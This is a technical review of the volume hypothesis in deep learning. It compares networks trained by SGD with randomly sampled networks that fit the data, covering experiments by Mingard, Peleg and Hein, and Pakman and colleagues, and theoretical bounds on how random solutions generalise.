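In some cases, gradient flow without noise selects functions exactly by volume. One example is the earlier network that outputs wx + b and must produce 6 at input 1. Gradient flow changes w and b by equal amounts, so w − b keeps its starting value. If the starting weights are independent standard normal draws, w − b has the same distribution after training as it has among random weights that satisfy w + b = 6. In both cases, w has mean 3 and standard deviation 0.71. Each value of w gives a different function, so the two distributions over functions also match.

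The match between trained networks and random weights that fit the example depends on the starting distribution. Starting both weights at exactly zero breaks the match, because training no longer starts from the distribution that defines the volume, and every run ends at w = b = 3. Giving w twice the starting spread of b also breaks it. Trained networks still have an average w of 3, but random weights drawn from that same distribution that fit the example have an average w of 4.8.

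If both weights in the network w₂·w₁·x start at zero, gradient descent never changes them, because the gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight. It therefore never reaches the solutions on the curve w₁w₂ = 6, even though they have plenty of volume.

SGD can also get stuck after reaching a low loss. If a network fits every example exactly under squared error, every batch has a gradient of zero, so SGD stops at the first such point it reaches. Langevin dynamics would keep moving along the zero-loss set.

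The blog post *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD* studies a related problem in models with one or two weights. A direction is degenerate at a minimum if the loss has zero curvature along it. The models output Q(w)·x, where Q is a polynomial in the weights, and must learn to output zero from noisy data. The post compares two choices of Q:

- With Q = (w₁² + w₂²)·w₁, the expected loss is at its minimum all along the line w₁ = 0. Away from the origin, Q still changes when w₁ changes, so batch noise pushes the weights off the line. The gradient then moves them towards the origin, where the posterior also concentrates as the amount of data grows.
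- With Q = (w₁² + w₂²)·w₁², the same line minimises the loss, but Q has zero slope everywhere on it. Every example's gradient is therefore zero there, whatever the noise in its target. In 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps, SGD stayed spread along the line, while the posterior again concentrated at the origin.

No barrier separates the line from the origin in the second model. SGD gets stuck because its noise disappears along degenerate directions, the directions that give a solution more volume. These models are tiny and use synthetic data, a limitation stated in the post, so they show that SGD can get stuck but not how often it does in large networks.

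Noise can also move weights along degenerate directions. In *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Ziyin, Wang and colleagues (2024) proved that for a broad class of symmetries, gradient noise produces a steady drift towards one point, whereas posterior sampling would spread the weights out along the direction. In *Stochastic Collapse*, Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023) identified sets of weights that SGD cannot leave once it enters them, many of which correspond to simpler subnetworks. They argue that gradient noise draws training towards these sets. SGD could therefore favour simple solutions for reasons other than their volume.

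### What the between-basin version assumes

Scherlis and Belrose find a weaker version more realistic. It allows training to distribute weights unevenly within a basin, but requires the probability of ending in each low-loss region to be proportional to that region's prior volume. They also endorse a looser version, which they derive by splitting the odds of ending in region A rather than region B into two factors:

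P(A)/P(B) = (volume of A / volume of B) × (density in A / density in B)

Density here is the probability that training ends in a region divided by the probability that a random draw lands there, so the equation is true by definition. The between-basin version requires the density ratio to be close to 1, while the looser version requires only that the volume ratio matter more than the density ratio. Both fail on the line of length 1 described earlier, where the volume ratio is 1/3 and the density ratio is 12. In real networks, though, volumes can differ by many orders of magnitude. If A had 10²⁰ times the volume of B, a density ratio of 1/1,000 would still leave A 10¹⁷ times as likely as B. It is an open question whether densities in real networks differ by only that much.

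When noise is too weak to move training from one basin to another, the starting weights determine which basin a run ends in. The between-basin version of the volume argument therefore assumes that the size of a basin of attraction scales with its low-loss volume.

A one-weight loss from *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD* shows how the share of gradient descent runs that end at a minimum can differ from that minimum's share of the low-loss volume. With its minima placed at 1 and −1, the loss is (w − 1)⁶(w + 1)⁴, which peaks between them at w = −0.2. Gradient descent from a uniformly random start between the minima therefore ends at 1 in 60% of runs. The minimum at 1 is also flatter, and it has about 85% of the weights with a loss below 10⁻⁶ and about 95% of those with a loss below 10⁻¹². Its share of the volume approaches 100% as the cutoff shrinks, while its share of runs stays at 60%. In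 the post's SGD experiments on this loss, no run escaped from the less flat minimum.

Noise can sometimes correct such a mismatch. The loss (w + 1.8)²(w − 1.8)⁴ has a sharp minimum at −1.8 and a flat one at 1.8. After 500 steps, almost all of 10,000 SGD runs were at the flat minimum, because unusual batches had pushed runs out of the sharp one. This happened only when the learning rate was high enough.

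The between-basin version also doesn't apply when one connected basin contains many functions, as the line w + b = 6 does. Predicting which function a network learns then requires a further assumption about how training distributes solutions within the basin.

As a more direct test, Scherlis and Belrose suggest estimating the volume of starting weights that lead to a given trained behaviour. Researchers could then compare this volume with the low-loss volume. For small enough problems, they can make the comparison by training many networks and sampling many others at random.

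## Comparing trained networks with random sampling, function by function

Mingard and colleagues trained up to a million copies of a network from different random weights, counted how often each function appeared, and compared these frequencies with the functions' probabilities under random sampling. They did this for networks that classify images, film reviews and radar signals. The frequencies and probabilities agreed closely on simple image tasks, but much less closely when the training set was small or some of its labels were wrong.

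### Counting the functions that training finds

The main task was to classify handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset as even or odd. The training set S had 10,000 images, and a separate test set had 100. A network's function was the string of labels it gave those 100 images, so networks that fitted S could compute 2¹⁰⁰ (about 1.3 × 10³⁰) different functions.

For a function f that fits S, the posterior probability is

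P_B(f|S) = P(f) / P(S)

where P(S) is the total prior probability of all functions that fit S. To estimate P_OPT(f|S), the researchers repeated three steps:

1. Draw starting weights at random from a bell-shaped distribution.
2. Train until the first epoch (a full pass through the training set) at which the network labels every training image correctly. Discard the run if it takes too long.
3. Record the network's labels on the 100 test images.

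The share of runs that produced f is the estimate of P_OPT(f|S). Most experiments used between 10,000 and 1,000,000 runs.

Guess-and-check would estimate P_B(f|S) directly, but a random network has almost no chance of labelling 10,000 images correctly. So the researchers needed a way to calculate this posterior without drawing weights.

### The Gaussian-process estimate

A random network's output is a sum of contributions from the neurons in its last hidden layer. If the layers are very wide, the outputs for several images are close to jointly normal. A distribution over functions whose outputs are jointly normal is called a Gaussian process, and random networks follow one exactly in the limit of infinite width. The correlation between the outputs for two images depends on the architecture and on how similar the images are.

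To see how it gives a posterior, suppose that the outputs for two images each have mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. A positive output means label 1. Only the first image is in the training set, and its label is 1. There are two ways to use that label:

- Under squared error, the first output must be very close to the target value, +1. The second output then has mean 0.9 and standard deviation 0.44, so it is positive with probability 98%.
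- Guess-and-check requires only that the first output be positive. The second is then positive with probability 86%.

The posterior under the squared-error condition has an exact formula for any number of images, so Mingard and colleagues could draw samples from it and record the signs. This is not exactly P_B as defined above, but they expected the difference to be small.

The guess-and-check condition has no usable formula for 10,000 images, so for networks trained with cross-entropy (the average of −log p), the researchers used a further approximation called expectation propagation. It replaces each sign requirement with a bell-shaped weighting, then adjusts the weightings in turn until their means and variances match those of the original requirements. The result is a normal distribution, which is easy to work with.

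### Agreement on handwritten digits

The main network had two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU neurons. Mingard and colleagues trained it a million times with SGD and squared error, and drew a million samples from the posterior. The two sets had 913 functions in common, which accounted for 97.70% of the training runs and 99.96% of the posterior samples. A function's probability under SGD typically differed from its posterior probability by less than a factor of ten.

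The same few tens of functions made up 90% of the total in both samples. Trained networks mislabelled 1.88% of the test images on average, slightly more than the 1.61% for the posterior samples.

The researchers also used expectation propagation to estimate P_B for functions with anywhere from 0 to 100 test errors. The estimates ranged over hundreds of orders of magnitude and fell roughly exponentially as errors increased. The steepness matters because over half of all functions make between 47 and 53 errors, while only about one in 10²⁵ makes three or fewer. The claim that P_OPT falls in the same way is a conjecture, because no one can count how often training reaches functions that never appear in a million runs.

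The 913 shared functions are weaker evidence than they appear to be. Some test images were far harder than others, and networks made errors on different images almost independently. Multiplying the error rates of the 100 images therefore predicted the probability of a whole function well. P_B and P_OPT match closely, largely because randomly sampled and trained networks mislabel a few hard images at similar rates.

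### Other networks and datasets

The researchers also found correlations between P_B and P_OPT in several other settings. In one, fully connected and convolutional networks sorted Fashion-MNIST clothing images into two groups. A convolutional network applies the same small filter across the whole image. With one convolutional network trained on squared error, training and posterior sampling both produced the same function more than 99% of the time.

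They also used an LSTM, a network that reads text one word at a time, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. For networks trained with squared error, the table shows the share of each sample that belonged to functions found by both methods.

| Data and network | Training examples | Test examples | Share of posterior samples | Share of training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 10,000 | 100 | 99.96% | 97.7% |
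| Digits with 20% of training labels randomised, fully connected | 10,000 | 50 | 99.3% | 24.3% |
| Film reviews, LSTM | 45,000 | 50 | 54.1% | 77.0% |
| Radar signals, fully connected | 301 | 50 | 43.1% | 99.8% |

When probability is spread thinly over many functions, even two samples from the same distribution will have few functions in common, so a low share does not always mean that the distributions differ. The film-review figures also come from only 2,200 training runs.

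This can't explain the whole result for randomised labels, because the average error rates differed too. Trained networks mislabelled 13.4% of the test images on average, compared with 5.8% for the posterior samples. Training found almost all the functions with high posterior probability, but most runs ended at functions with low posterior probability.

Mingard and colleagues attribute this to a weaker bias in the posterior. Their heuristic argument, like the looser version of the volume hypothesis, depends on differences in volume being large enough to outweigh other influences on training, and randomised labels make those differences smaller. Small training sets had a similar effect. With only 1,000 digits, about 40% of one optimiser's runs produced functions that posterior sampling also found, and the correlation became much tighter as the training set grew.

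### What optimisers and batch sizes change

P_B does not depend on the optimiser, so if two optimisers give different results, at least one of them departs from it. Mingard and colleagues trained the digit network with four variants of SGD that adjust the step size separately for each weight, all with cross-entropy and batches of 128 images. The table gives the average test error when training stopped at the first epoch without training errors, and after "overtraining", which continued for 64 such epochs.

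| Optimiser | First epoch without errors | After overtraining |
|---|---|---|
| Adagrad | 2.63% | 2.19% |
| Adam | 2.20% | 1.73% |
| Adadelta | 1.23% | 1.17% |
| RMSprop | 1.02% | 1.01% |

P_OPT correlated with P_B for all four optimizers. Adam and Adagrad produced very similar frequencies, as did RMSprop and Adadelta, but the two pairs differed noticeably from each other. Adam with batches of 32 closely resembled RMSprop with batches of 128.

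Adam's error rose from 1.13% with batches of 32 to 2.67% with batches of 512. Quadrupling the learning rate for batches of 512 reduced the error to 2.14% and made the frequencies of the most common functions nearly match those for batches of 128. With squared-error loss, larger batches improved accuracy instead.

The paper calls these second-order effects. It distinguishes why overparameterised networks generalise at all from how tuning improves them, and argues that P_B explains why they generalise at all. That is reasonable for solutions with very different volumes. But the choice of optimiser alone changed the error rate by a factor of 2.6, so P_B is a poor guide when two solutions have similar volumes.

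### Errors in the posterior estimate

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) object in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* that results based on infinite width do not directly apply to real networks, which have finite width. Mingard and colleagues chose wide layers to reduce this problem. They also ran one experiment without the Gaussian process, using the small network with seven binary inputs described earlier.

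For each of seven target functions, they trained this network on 32 of the 128 possible inputs. They also drew random weights 10¹⁰ times and kept the draws that fitted those 32 inputs, which is guess-and-check. Here a function was the full list of 128 outputs, so networks counted as equal only if they agreed on every possible input. (They could still compute those outputs by different mechanisms.)

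The probabilities from training and guess-and-check were correlated and of similar size. With cross-entropy, SGD found the most probable function about twice as often as guess-and-check did. This comparison is the most direct evidence in the paper, but the researchers tested only favourable cases, because guess-and-check needs targets that random weights produce fairly often.

The same experiment showed that expectation propagation worked well for the simplest targets but greatly underestimated probabilities for more complex ones. In the larger experiments, the researchers corrected for this by multiplying all the estimates for a system by a constant so that they summed to 1. The constant was 3.59 for the digits, 97 for the radar signals and 115,000 for the film reviews. This scaling keeps the ratios between functions but removes any disagreement about their overall level, so the cross-entropy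 results show only that the relative probabilities are correlated. The main digit result is unaffected because it used squared error.

### Small test sets, easy images and early stopping

Many different classifiers count as the same function on a test set of 100 images, but Mingard and colleagues kept the set small because doubling its size roughly squares the number of runs needed. For example, if the most common function on 100 images had a probability of 0.2, and 10,000 images behaved like 100 independent sets of 100, the most common function on all of them would have a probability of about 10⁻⁷⁰. They repeated one experiment with a second set of 100 images and got similar results. They also suggest extrapolating to larger sets by using the fact that errors are nearly independent, but no one could check such an extrapolation by counting.

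Another objection is that the images are easy. Any two classifiers that are 98% accurate will agree on most of them, even if they are otherwise dissimilar. One result in the paper partly answers this. The neural tangent kernel describes gradient descent with infinitely small steps in an infinitely wide network. Its average error was 1.69%, between those of SGD and the posterior, yet the functions it found accounted for only 65.8% of the SGD runs, so similar accuracy doesn't guarantee the same distribution over functions. A better control would be an equally accurate classifier of a different kind, such as one that copies the label of the most similar training image. The researchers acknowledge that the optimiser may have more influence on harder tasks.

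The main experiments also stopped training as soon as the network made no training errors, when its weights had only just entered the zero-error region, whereas random sampling draws from the whole region. The overtraining runs address this difference, and with cross-entropy brought P_OPT somewhat closer to P_B.

Training also stopped too early to mix as Langevin dynamics would, so such mixing can't explain the agreement. Mingard and colleagues suggest an analogy with the evolution of RNA. Simulated evolution tends to find the folded structures that the most sequences produce, because it encounters them first. The analogy is plausible, but they say it needs further work.

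### Sampling the posterior of finite networks

Other researchers have sampled the posterior of larger finite networks directly. Their results are less favourable to the idea that SGD is a Bayesian sampler, but the researchers mostly compared accuracy rather than how often each function appears. They averaged the predictions of many sampled networks and compared the accuracy of this average with that of trained networks.

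Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, used a form of Langevin dynamics with momentum and small batches to sample weights from a density proportional to exp(−U/T). Here U is the total training loss minus the log of the prior density, and T is the temperature. At T = 1 this density is the posterior, and lower temperatures concentrate the samples on weights with low U. Setting T to 0.1 is roughly like counting every training example ten times.

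On CIFAR-10, averaging samples at T = 1 gave worse predictions than a single network trained with SGD. At temperatures below 0.1, the average did much better and outperformed SGD. For film reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2. Such a large gap at T = 1 would be surprising if P_B and P_OPT matched, but the experiment does not test P_B exactly, because P_B requires a perfect fit to the training labels and the posterior at T = 1 also includes networks that make some training errors.

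Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, reached a different conclusion using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a more accurate sampler that requires far more computation. It gives the weights a random push, simulates how they would slide across the surface of U, then accepts or rejects the new position to correct for errors in the simulation. They used the full training set at every step. On CIFAR-10, drawing 720 samples took as much computation as more than 60 million epochs of ordinary training.

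At T = 1, the average of these samples was more accurate than both a single SGD network and an average of 50 SGD networks. The second comparison is fairer because averaging alone usually improves accuracy. Izmailov and colleagues attribute most of the earlier problem to data augmentation, which adds altered copies of training images. When they turned it off in Wenzel and colleagues' code, the advantage of low temperatures disappeared. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) complicates this explanation because it reproduces the advantage separately through augmentation, the choice of prior, and curation (keeping only examples with clear labels).

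Posterior samples can be accurate at T = 1 without computing the same functions as trained networks. Izmailov and colleagues found that averaging the samples gave measurably different predictions from averaging SGD networks, and the difference was largest on corrupted images, such as photographs with added noise. The posterior average was less robust than the SGD average, and under heavy corruption it did worse than even a single SGD network. Close agreement on ordinary test images may therefore not extend to unusual inputs.

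These samples may not represent the whole posterior well. Izmailov and colleagues ran three separate chains of samples and found that for 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10, one chain captured nearly as much variety as all three. But some weights had clearly different distributions in different chains. *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) reanalysed the samples and found that accuracy on some kinds of corruption differed by up to 8% between chains, far more than within a chain. Part of the apparent difference between the posterior and SGD on corrupted images could therefore come from incomplete sampling.

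More recent work also suggests that the match between trained networks and random sampling depends on the amount of data. Pakman and colleagues estimated the volumes of finite networks with binary weights and found that the accuracy advantage of gradient training over random sampling generally shrank as the training set grew from 30 to 600 images. Mingard and colleagues used a different method and saw the same trend between 1,000 and 20,000 images.

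## Whether randomly sampled networks generalise as well as trained ones

Comparing average accuracy is a coarser test than matching functions one by one. If most of the weight settings that fit a training set also do well on new data, then networks found by guess-and-check should be about as accurate as trained ones. Pakman and colleagues define the volume hypothesis as a claim about the test accuracy of typical solutions. A clear difference in average accuracy would show that P_B and P_OPT differ, which would count against the idea that training samples by volume. Equal accuracy would support the idea only weakly, because two different distributions can have the same average accuracy.

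### Guess-and-check with a few images

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2022), in *Loss landscapes are all you need*, ran guess-and-check on small convolutional networks for two-class image classification. They drew each weight uniformly between −1 and 1 and kept the networks that fitted the training data. These networks were about as accurate as SGD-trained networks with a similar loss. Chiang and colleagues concluded that good generalisation comes mainly from the architecture, and that SGD's bias towards particular solutions is secondary.

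Matching networks by loss is difficult because rescaling the weights can change the loss without changing the predicted labels. In a ReLU network without threshold terms, doubling every weight in one layer doubles the outputs, which lowers the cross-entropy loss if all the predicted labels are correct. Chiang and colleagues therefore divided each network's output by the product of its layers' weight norms before computing the loss.

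Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison and traced the agreement to the starting weights. With each method, they collected 2,000 networks that perfectly fit 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With starting weights between −1 and 1, SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy on new images and guess-and-check 82.8%. With Kaiming initialisation, which is the usual choice in practice and scales each layer's weights to its size, SGD averaged 96.3%. Large starting weights produce large outputs, so the loss and its gradients are already tiny when the network labels the last training image correctly, and SGD effectively stops.

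Guess-and-check gave similar results for every starting distribution tested. Rescaling a layer doesn't change the labels a network predicts, so it can't change P_B, but it changed the accuracy of SGD by more than 12 percentage points. Since P_OPT therefore differs between the two scales, P_B can match it for at most one of them.

A defender of the volume hypothesis could reply that the hypothesis only compares solutions with equal training loss, whereas well-initialised SGD reaches much lower normalised losses than guess-and-check ever does. Peleg and Hein partly tested this objection by stopping SGD after one epoch, when its normalised losses were comparable to those of guess-and-check. SGD was still more accurate at the same normalised loss. They also started SGD from networks that guess-and-check had found. Test accuracy rose in almost every case, and the final networks looked no different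 from those that SGD reached from an ordinary initialisation.

The two teams also disagreed about width. Chiang and colleagues reported that wider random networks generalise better, again at a fixed normalised loss. Peleg and Hein argue that dividing by weight norms is misleading when comparing networks of different widths. When they divided instead by an estimate of how steeply the output can change with the input, wider random networks were less accurate at a fixed loss. Because the result depended on the normalisation, they based their main conclusions on plain average accuracy, which doesn't require normalisation. By that measure, wider networks did better when trained with SGD, but about the same when found by guess-and-check. The probability that a random network fitted the training images didn't change with width either.

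Adding layers always made the random networks less accurate, while the networks trained with SGD either got worse or stayed the same. Peleg and Hein therefore attribute the effect of depth to the architecture and the effect of width to SGD. They don't claim that depth is harmful in general, since deep networks often do well when data are plentiful.

The training sets had at most 32 images, because guess-and-check needs exponentially more attempts as the training set grows. With two classes, random guessing would label 16 images correctly about once in 65,000 attempts, and 32 images about once in 4 billion. With ten classes and 600 images, it would succeed once in 10⁶⁰⁰ attempts.

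### How the Wang-Landau algorithm counts rare networks

Researchers in statistical physics use the Wang-Landau algorithm to count the states of a system at each energy, including very rare ones. For a network with binary weights (−1 or 1), the aim is to estimate g(A, Q), the number of weight settings with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q.

The method takes a random walk through the weight settings, making moves into common kinds of network less likely. Suppose a million settings have 70% test accuracy and only one has 90%. A walk that moved freely would spend about a millionth of its time at the 90% setting. If the walk accepts only one in a million attempts to leave that setting, it spends equal time at each accuracy. The acceptance probability that equalises the time therefore gives the ratio of 70% settings to 90% settings.

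The counts are unknown at the start, so the algorithm estimates them as it goes:

1. Set every g(A, Q) to 1, start an empty tally of visits, and set a factor f to e (about 2.718).
2. Flip a few randomly chosen weights and work out the new network's training and test accuracy.
3. Accept the new weights with probability g(current)/g(new), or with certainty if this ratio exceeds 1. Otherwise keep the old weights.
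4. Multiply the estimate g for the resulting pair of accuracies by f, and add one to its tally.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the tally is nearly flat, for example when the least-visited pair has at least 80% of the average number of visits. Then clear the tally, replace f with its square root, and continue.
6. Stop when f is very close to 1.

Each time the walk visits a pair of accuracies, its estimate for that pair grows, which makes later moves into that pair less likely. The walk visits all pairs about equally often once the estimates are proportional to the true counts. Early estimates are crude because each visit changes them by a large factor, and shrinking f makes later corrections finer. The final estimates are correct only up to a common constant, which is enough to find the most common test accuracy among networks that fit the training set.

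*Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (Zhang, 2022) was an early application to neural networks. It studied a small fully connected network that classified points on spirals. In this line of work, entropy means the logarithm of a region's volume, not the balance between a function's outputs. At zero training error or very low training loss, the parameter settings that took up the most volume had very high test accuracy, and this accuracy rose with the network's depth.

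Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, extended the approach to several classification and regression tasks. They used a variant of Wang-Landau based on molecular dynamics, which treats the network's weights as the positions of moving particles. According to Pakman and colleagues' summary, typical networks with a low training loss generalised as well as or better than networks trained with carefully optimised SGD in many of the models. In one example the advantage disappeared once the network was wide enough, and the journal version, *High entropy advantage in neural networks generalizability* (2026), reports a larger advantage in narrower networks. This is compatible with Peleg and Hein's finding that greater width improves generalisation for SGD but not for random sampling.

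*Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* describes cases where sampling networks by volume would give better generalisation than training does. It studies grokking, a delayed jump in test accuracy long after a network has fitted its training set, and compares it to a liquid that cools too fast and sets as a disordered glass. On this account, gradient-based training traps the network in solutions that don't generalise, even though those that do take up more volume. Typical networks had a larger advantage over trained ones than in the earlier work. An experimental optimiser based on Wang-Landau molecular dynamics removed the delay.

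### From 30 to 600 training images

Peleg and Hein used tiny training sets, while Yang and colleagues used much larger ones. Pakman and colleagues suspected that this explained the conflict and tested sizes in between. They trained and sampled networks with binary weights on 30, 300 or 600 images from MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, with equal numbers from each of the ten classes. The base network had one convolutional layer, two fully connected layers and 75,958 weights. A deeper version had a second convolutional layer, and a wider one had 128 hidden neurons instead of 64.

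To save time, the researchers split the range of accuracies into overlapping windows, ran a separate walk in each, and let neighbouring walks exchange networks. They also included only networks with at most five training errors and test accuracies in a band around the peak. Even so, the longest run took 645 hours, almost four weeks, with nearly a billion steps per walk.

The number of networks with no training errors fell steeply on both sides of the most common test accuracy, so one picked at random would almost certainly have an accuracy close to it. The table compares this most common accuracy with the average for networks trained by gradient descent on the full training set. The gradient method stores a continuous value for each weight but uses only its sign when computing outputs.

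| Data and network | 30 images: random / trained | 300 images: random / trained | 600 images: random / trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 28.5% / 58.7% | 66.6% / 83.2% | 75.0% / 88.5% |
| MNIST, deeper | 29.5% / 55.2% | 70.5% / 78.8% | 72.9% / 85.5% |
| MNIST, wider | 30.9% / 59.5% | 68.7% / 84.1% | 77.1% / 89.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 31.7% / 58.8% | 62.1% / 76.5% | 67.3% / 76.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 32.4% / 53.6% | 61.5% / 72.8% | 65.6% / 71.0% |
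| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 33.4% / 61.2% | 62.0% / 77.5% | 68.1% / 79.6% |

Networks trained by gradient descent generalised better than randomly sampled ones in every case, but the gap generally narrowed as the training set grew. For the base network on MNIST, it fell from 30.2 percentage points to 13.5. The gap widened only for the deeper network on MNIST, from 8.3 points at 300 images to 12.6 at 600. Training runs of that network varied by about 5 points, so the increase may be noise. Networks trained by SGD with small batches also generalised better than the sampled ones in every case, though usually by less than those trained by gradient descent. In three of the six rows, their lead grew slightly between 300 and 600 images.

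Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser matters most when data are scarce. Many very different networks fit 30 images, and gradient descent finds ones that generalise unusually well. With more data, the networks that fit have a narrower range of test accuracies, and the typical accuracy gets closer to that of trained networks.

On MNIST, the trained networks' advantage shrinks with more images when measured in percentage points, but not when measured as a ratio of error rates. With 30 images, the typical random solution for the base network made 1.7 times as many errors as the trained networks (71.5% against 41.3%). With 600 images, it made 2.2 times as many (25.0% against 11.5%). The ratio also rose for the other two networks on MNIST between 30 and 600 images, but it fell for all three on Fashion-MNIST.

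These results also do not reproduce the finding of Yang and colleagues that typical networks can match or beat trained ones. Randomly sampled networks never generalised as well as trained ones, and saying that they would with more data is an extrapolation. The studies also differ in ways besides training set size. Pakman and colleagues restricted the weights to two values and counted every network without training errors, however narrow its margins, whereas Yang and colleagues compared networks at low loss. Either difference could account for part of the disagreement. Pakman and colleagues warn that binary networks differ from typical networks with continuous weights.

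### The narrow-teacher bound

Random solutions should improve with more data, and Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, proved a bound on how fast. Let p be the prior probability P(f) of the target function, the one that generated the labels. A network found by guess-and-check has a test error below ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of training examples N exceeds

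(−log p + 3 log(2/δ)) / ε

The proof treats guess-and-check as a search through a list of networks drawn before the training set. A network that computes the target function fits any training set, and one turns up after about 1/p draws on average, so the search covers roughly 1/p networks. Any particular network with an error rate of at least ε gets N random examples right with probability at most (1 − ε)ᴺ, which is below e^(−εN). The chance that at least one such network on the list fits the training set is then at most about e^(−εN)/p, which is small once εN is well above −log p. The full proof also accounts for the length of the search depending on the training set.

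The logarithm makes the bound useful even for very improbable functions. If p is 10⁻¹⁰⁰, guess-and-check would need far more draws than any computer could make, but about 4,900 examples would guarantee an error below 5% with 99% confidence.

To apply the bound, we need to know that p isn't too small. Buzaglo and colleagues assume that a narrow network, the teacher, computes the target function, and they ask how often a wider network with random weights computes the same function. Each weight is drawn uniformly from a fixed set of values that includes zero. The wide network matches the teacher if some of its neurons have the teacher's weights and all the connections into those neurons from surplus neurons are zero. The remaining weights can take any value because they can't affect the output.

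For example, a teacher might have 100 inputs, two hidden layers of 10 neurons and one output, and a student might have hidden layers of 1,000 neurons. The student has about 1.1 million weights, counting threshold terms, but only 12,021 of them need particular values for the student to copy the teacher. If each weight can take 256 values, p is at least 256^(−12,021). The bound then requires about 1.3 million examples for an error below 5%. Counting all the student's weights would give a figure 92 times larger, but 1.3 million is still far more examples than any of these experiments used for training. The theorem explains why a large network need not overfit, but the bound is too loose to predict the accuracies in the table.

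Most of the 12,021 fixed weights are zeros that disconnect surplus neurons, so doubling the student's width nearly doubles the bound. If each neuron has its own multiplier, as in some common training methods, two zeros are enough to switch off a surplus neuron, one for its multiplier and one for its threshold term. This reduces the count in the example to about 5,100.

In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) extended the argument to deep ReLU networks with continuous weights. Because an exact copy has probability zero when weights are continuous, they counted near-copies. Each copied weight can vary within a small interval, whose size depends on how robust the teacher's outputs are to small changes in its weights. For a teacher of width w and depth d, a student of width W and depth D, and n examples, the error of a random solution is at most of order wdWD/n, ignoring logarithmic factors.

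Madhow and Wang also allow an adversary to corrupt some of the labels, which the random network must still fit. If a fraction ε of labels is corrupt, the error bound levels off at about W × ε, where W is the network's width. With a width of 100 and 1% of labels corrupt, that product is already 1, so the bound guarantees nothing for realistic widths. Madhow and Wang acknowledge that nobody could use this learning rule in practice, but they study it to isolate the part of generalisation that comes from the architecture.

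All of these bounds assume that a small network can compute the target function, at least approximately. No one knows how small such a network could be for photographs. Pakman and colleagues also point out that a training set alone can't determine which solutions generalise well, since that depends on the target and the test inputs. They therefore regard the large volume of good solutions as a consequence of simplicity bias when the target is simple, rather than as a separate explanation.

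### Width and depth in matrix factorisation

Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) proved in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* that the hypothesis fails in one limit and holds in another. The task is to recover a hidden matrix from a few measurements, each a weighted sum of the matrix's entries. The learned matrix is a product of several weight matrices, which makes it a simple stand-in for a deep network. In the experiments, the hidden matrix had 25 entries and the training set had 15 measurements, so infinitely many matrices fitted the measurements perfectly. The hidden matrix also had rank one, meaning that every row was a multiple of the same row. A learner that favours low rank can therefore pick out the hidden matrix from the others that fit.

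With two weight matrices and width k, each entry of the product is a sum of k random terms. As k grows, the entries behave increasingly like independent draws from a normal distribution, and the 15 measurements then give no information about the directions they don't cover. Alexander and colleagues proved that for wide factorisations of any fixed depth, guess-and-check generalises no better than a single random draw that ignores the training data. The theorem applies to linear networks and to others with an anti-symmetric activation function such as tanh, where flipping the sign of the input flips the sign of the output. An earlier theorem shows that gradient descent from small starting weights recovers the hidden matrix in a two-layer linear network, so the hypothesis provably fails in at least that case.

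Depth has the opposite effect. Multiplying by a random matrix stretches some directions more than others, and these differences compound. If every matrix stretched one direction twice as much as the rest, the product of ten would stretch it 1,024 times as much. A product of many random matrices is therefore close to rank one even before it is fitted to any data. For a linear network and a rank-one target, the probability that guess-and-check fails to generalise falls in proportion to 1/depth. The proof also assumes sufficiently varied measurements and a rescaling that keeps the product at a fixed size.

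The width theorem is consistent with Buzaglo and colleagues' bound, which also gets worse as the student gets wider and, with a fixed number of examples, eventually guarantees nothing. The theorem fits Peleg and Hein's experiments only loosely, because their random classifiers stopped improving with width but did not deteriorate to chance. The two papers have opposite results on depth, plausibly because the depth theorem pairs an architecture biased towards rank one with a rank-one target, and an image classifier is not guaranteed such a match.

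Alexander and colleagues list further limits. The width theorem holds the permitted training loss fixed as the network widens, so it doesn't rule out good generalisation if the permitted loss is small enough at each width. It also doesn't cover ReLU. In the experiments, random sampling did worse in wider networks with linear, tanh and leaky ReLU activations (leaky ReLU shrinks negative inputs instead of setting them to zero). Gradient descent did well at every width with linear and tanh activations, but less well with leaky ReLU. Random sampling with ordinary ReLU needed too many draws to be practical.

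### Equal accuracy in unlike networks

The experiments and theorems here are about networks' outputs, so they don't test which mechanism produces them. Random and trained networks can be equally accurate and still have weights that differ in ways that affect how they respond to further training. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) compares networks sampled from high-volume regions with networks trained by AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, on modular arithmetic (addition and similar operations that wrap around like hours on a clock). Both kinds generalised well at first. After both had memorised new, noisy data, the sampled networks still scored about 95% on the original task, while the AdamW networks dropped to about 75%. The sampled networks' weight matrices also had a higher effective rank (roughly the number of independent directions a matrix uses). That difference existed before training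 on the noisy data but, like a difference in circuit size, it doesn't show that the two kinds of network used different algorithms.

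## Why agreement on functions leaves the mechanism open

Mingard and colleagues found that, on simple image tasks, training and random sampling produce the same functions at similar rates. But a network can usually compute a given function in more than one way, and P(f) sums the volumes of all of them. Volume could therefore predict the right function but the wrong mechanism.

### Splitting a function's volume

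Suppose a rule m(θ) assigns every weight setting θ to exactly one mechanism. The probability that random weights compute f by mechanism a is then

P(f, a) = ∫ 1[N(θ) = f] · 1[m(θ) = a] · p(θ) dθ

and if a, b and so on are all the mechanisms that compute f,

P(f) = P(f, a) + P(f, b) + …

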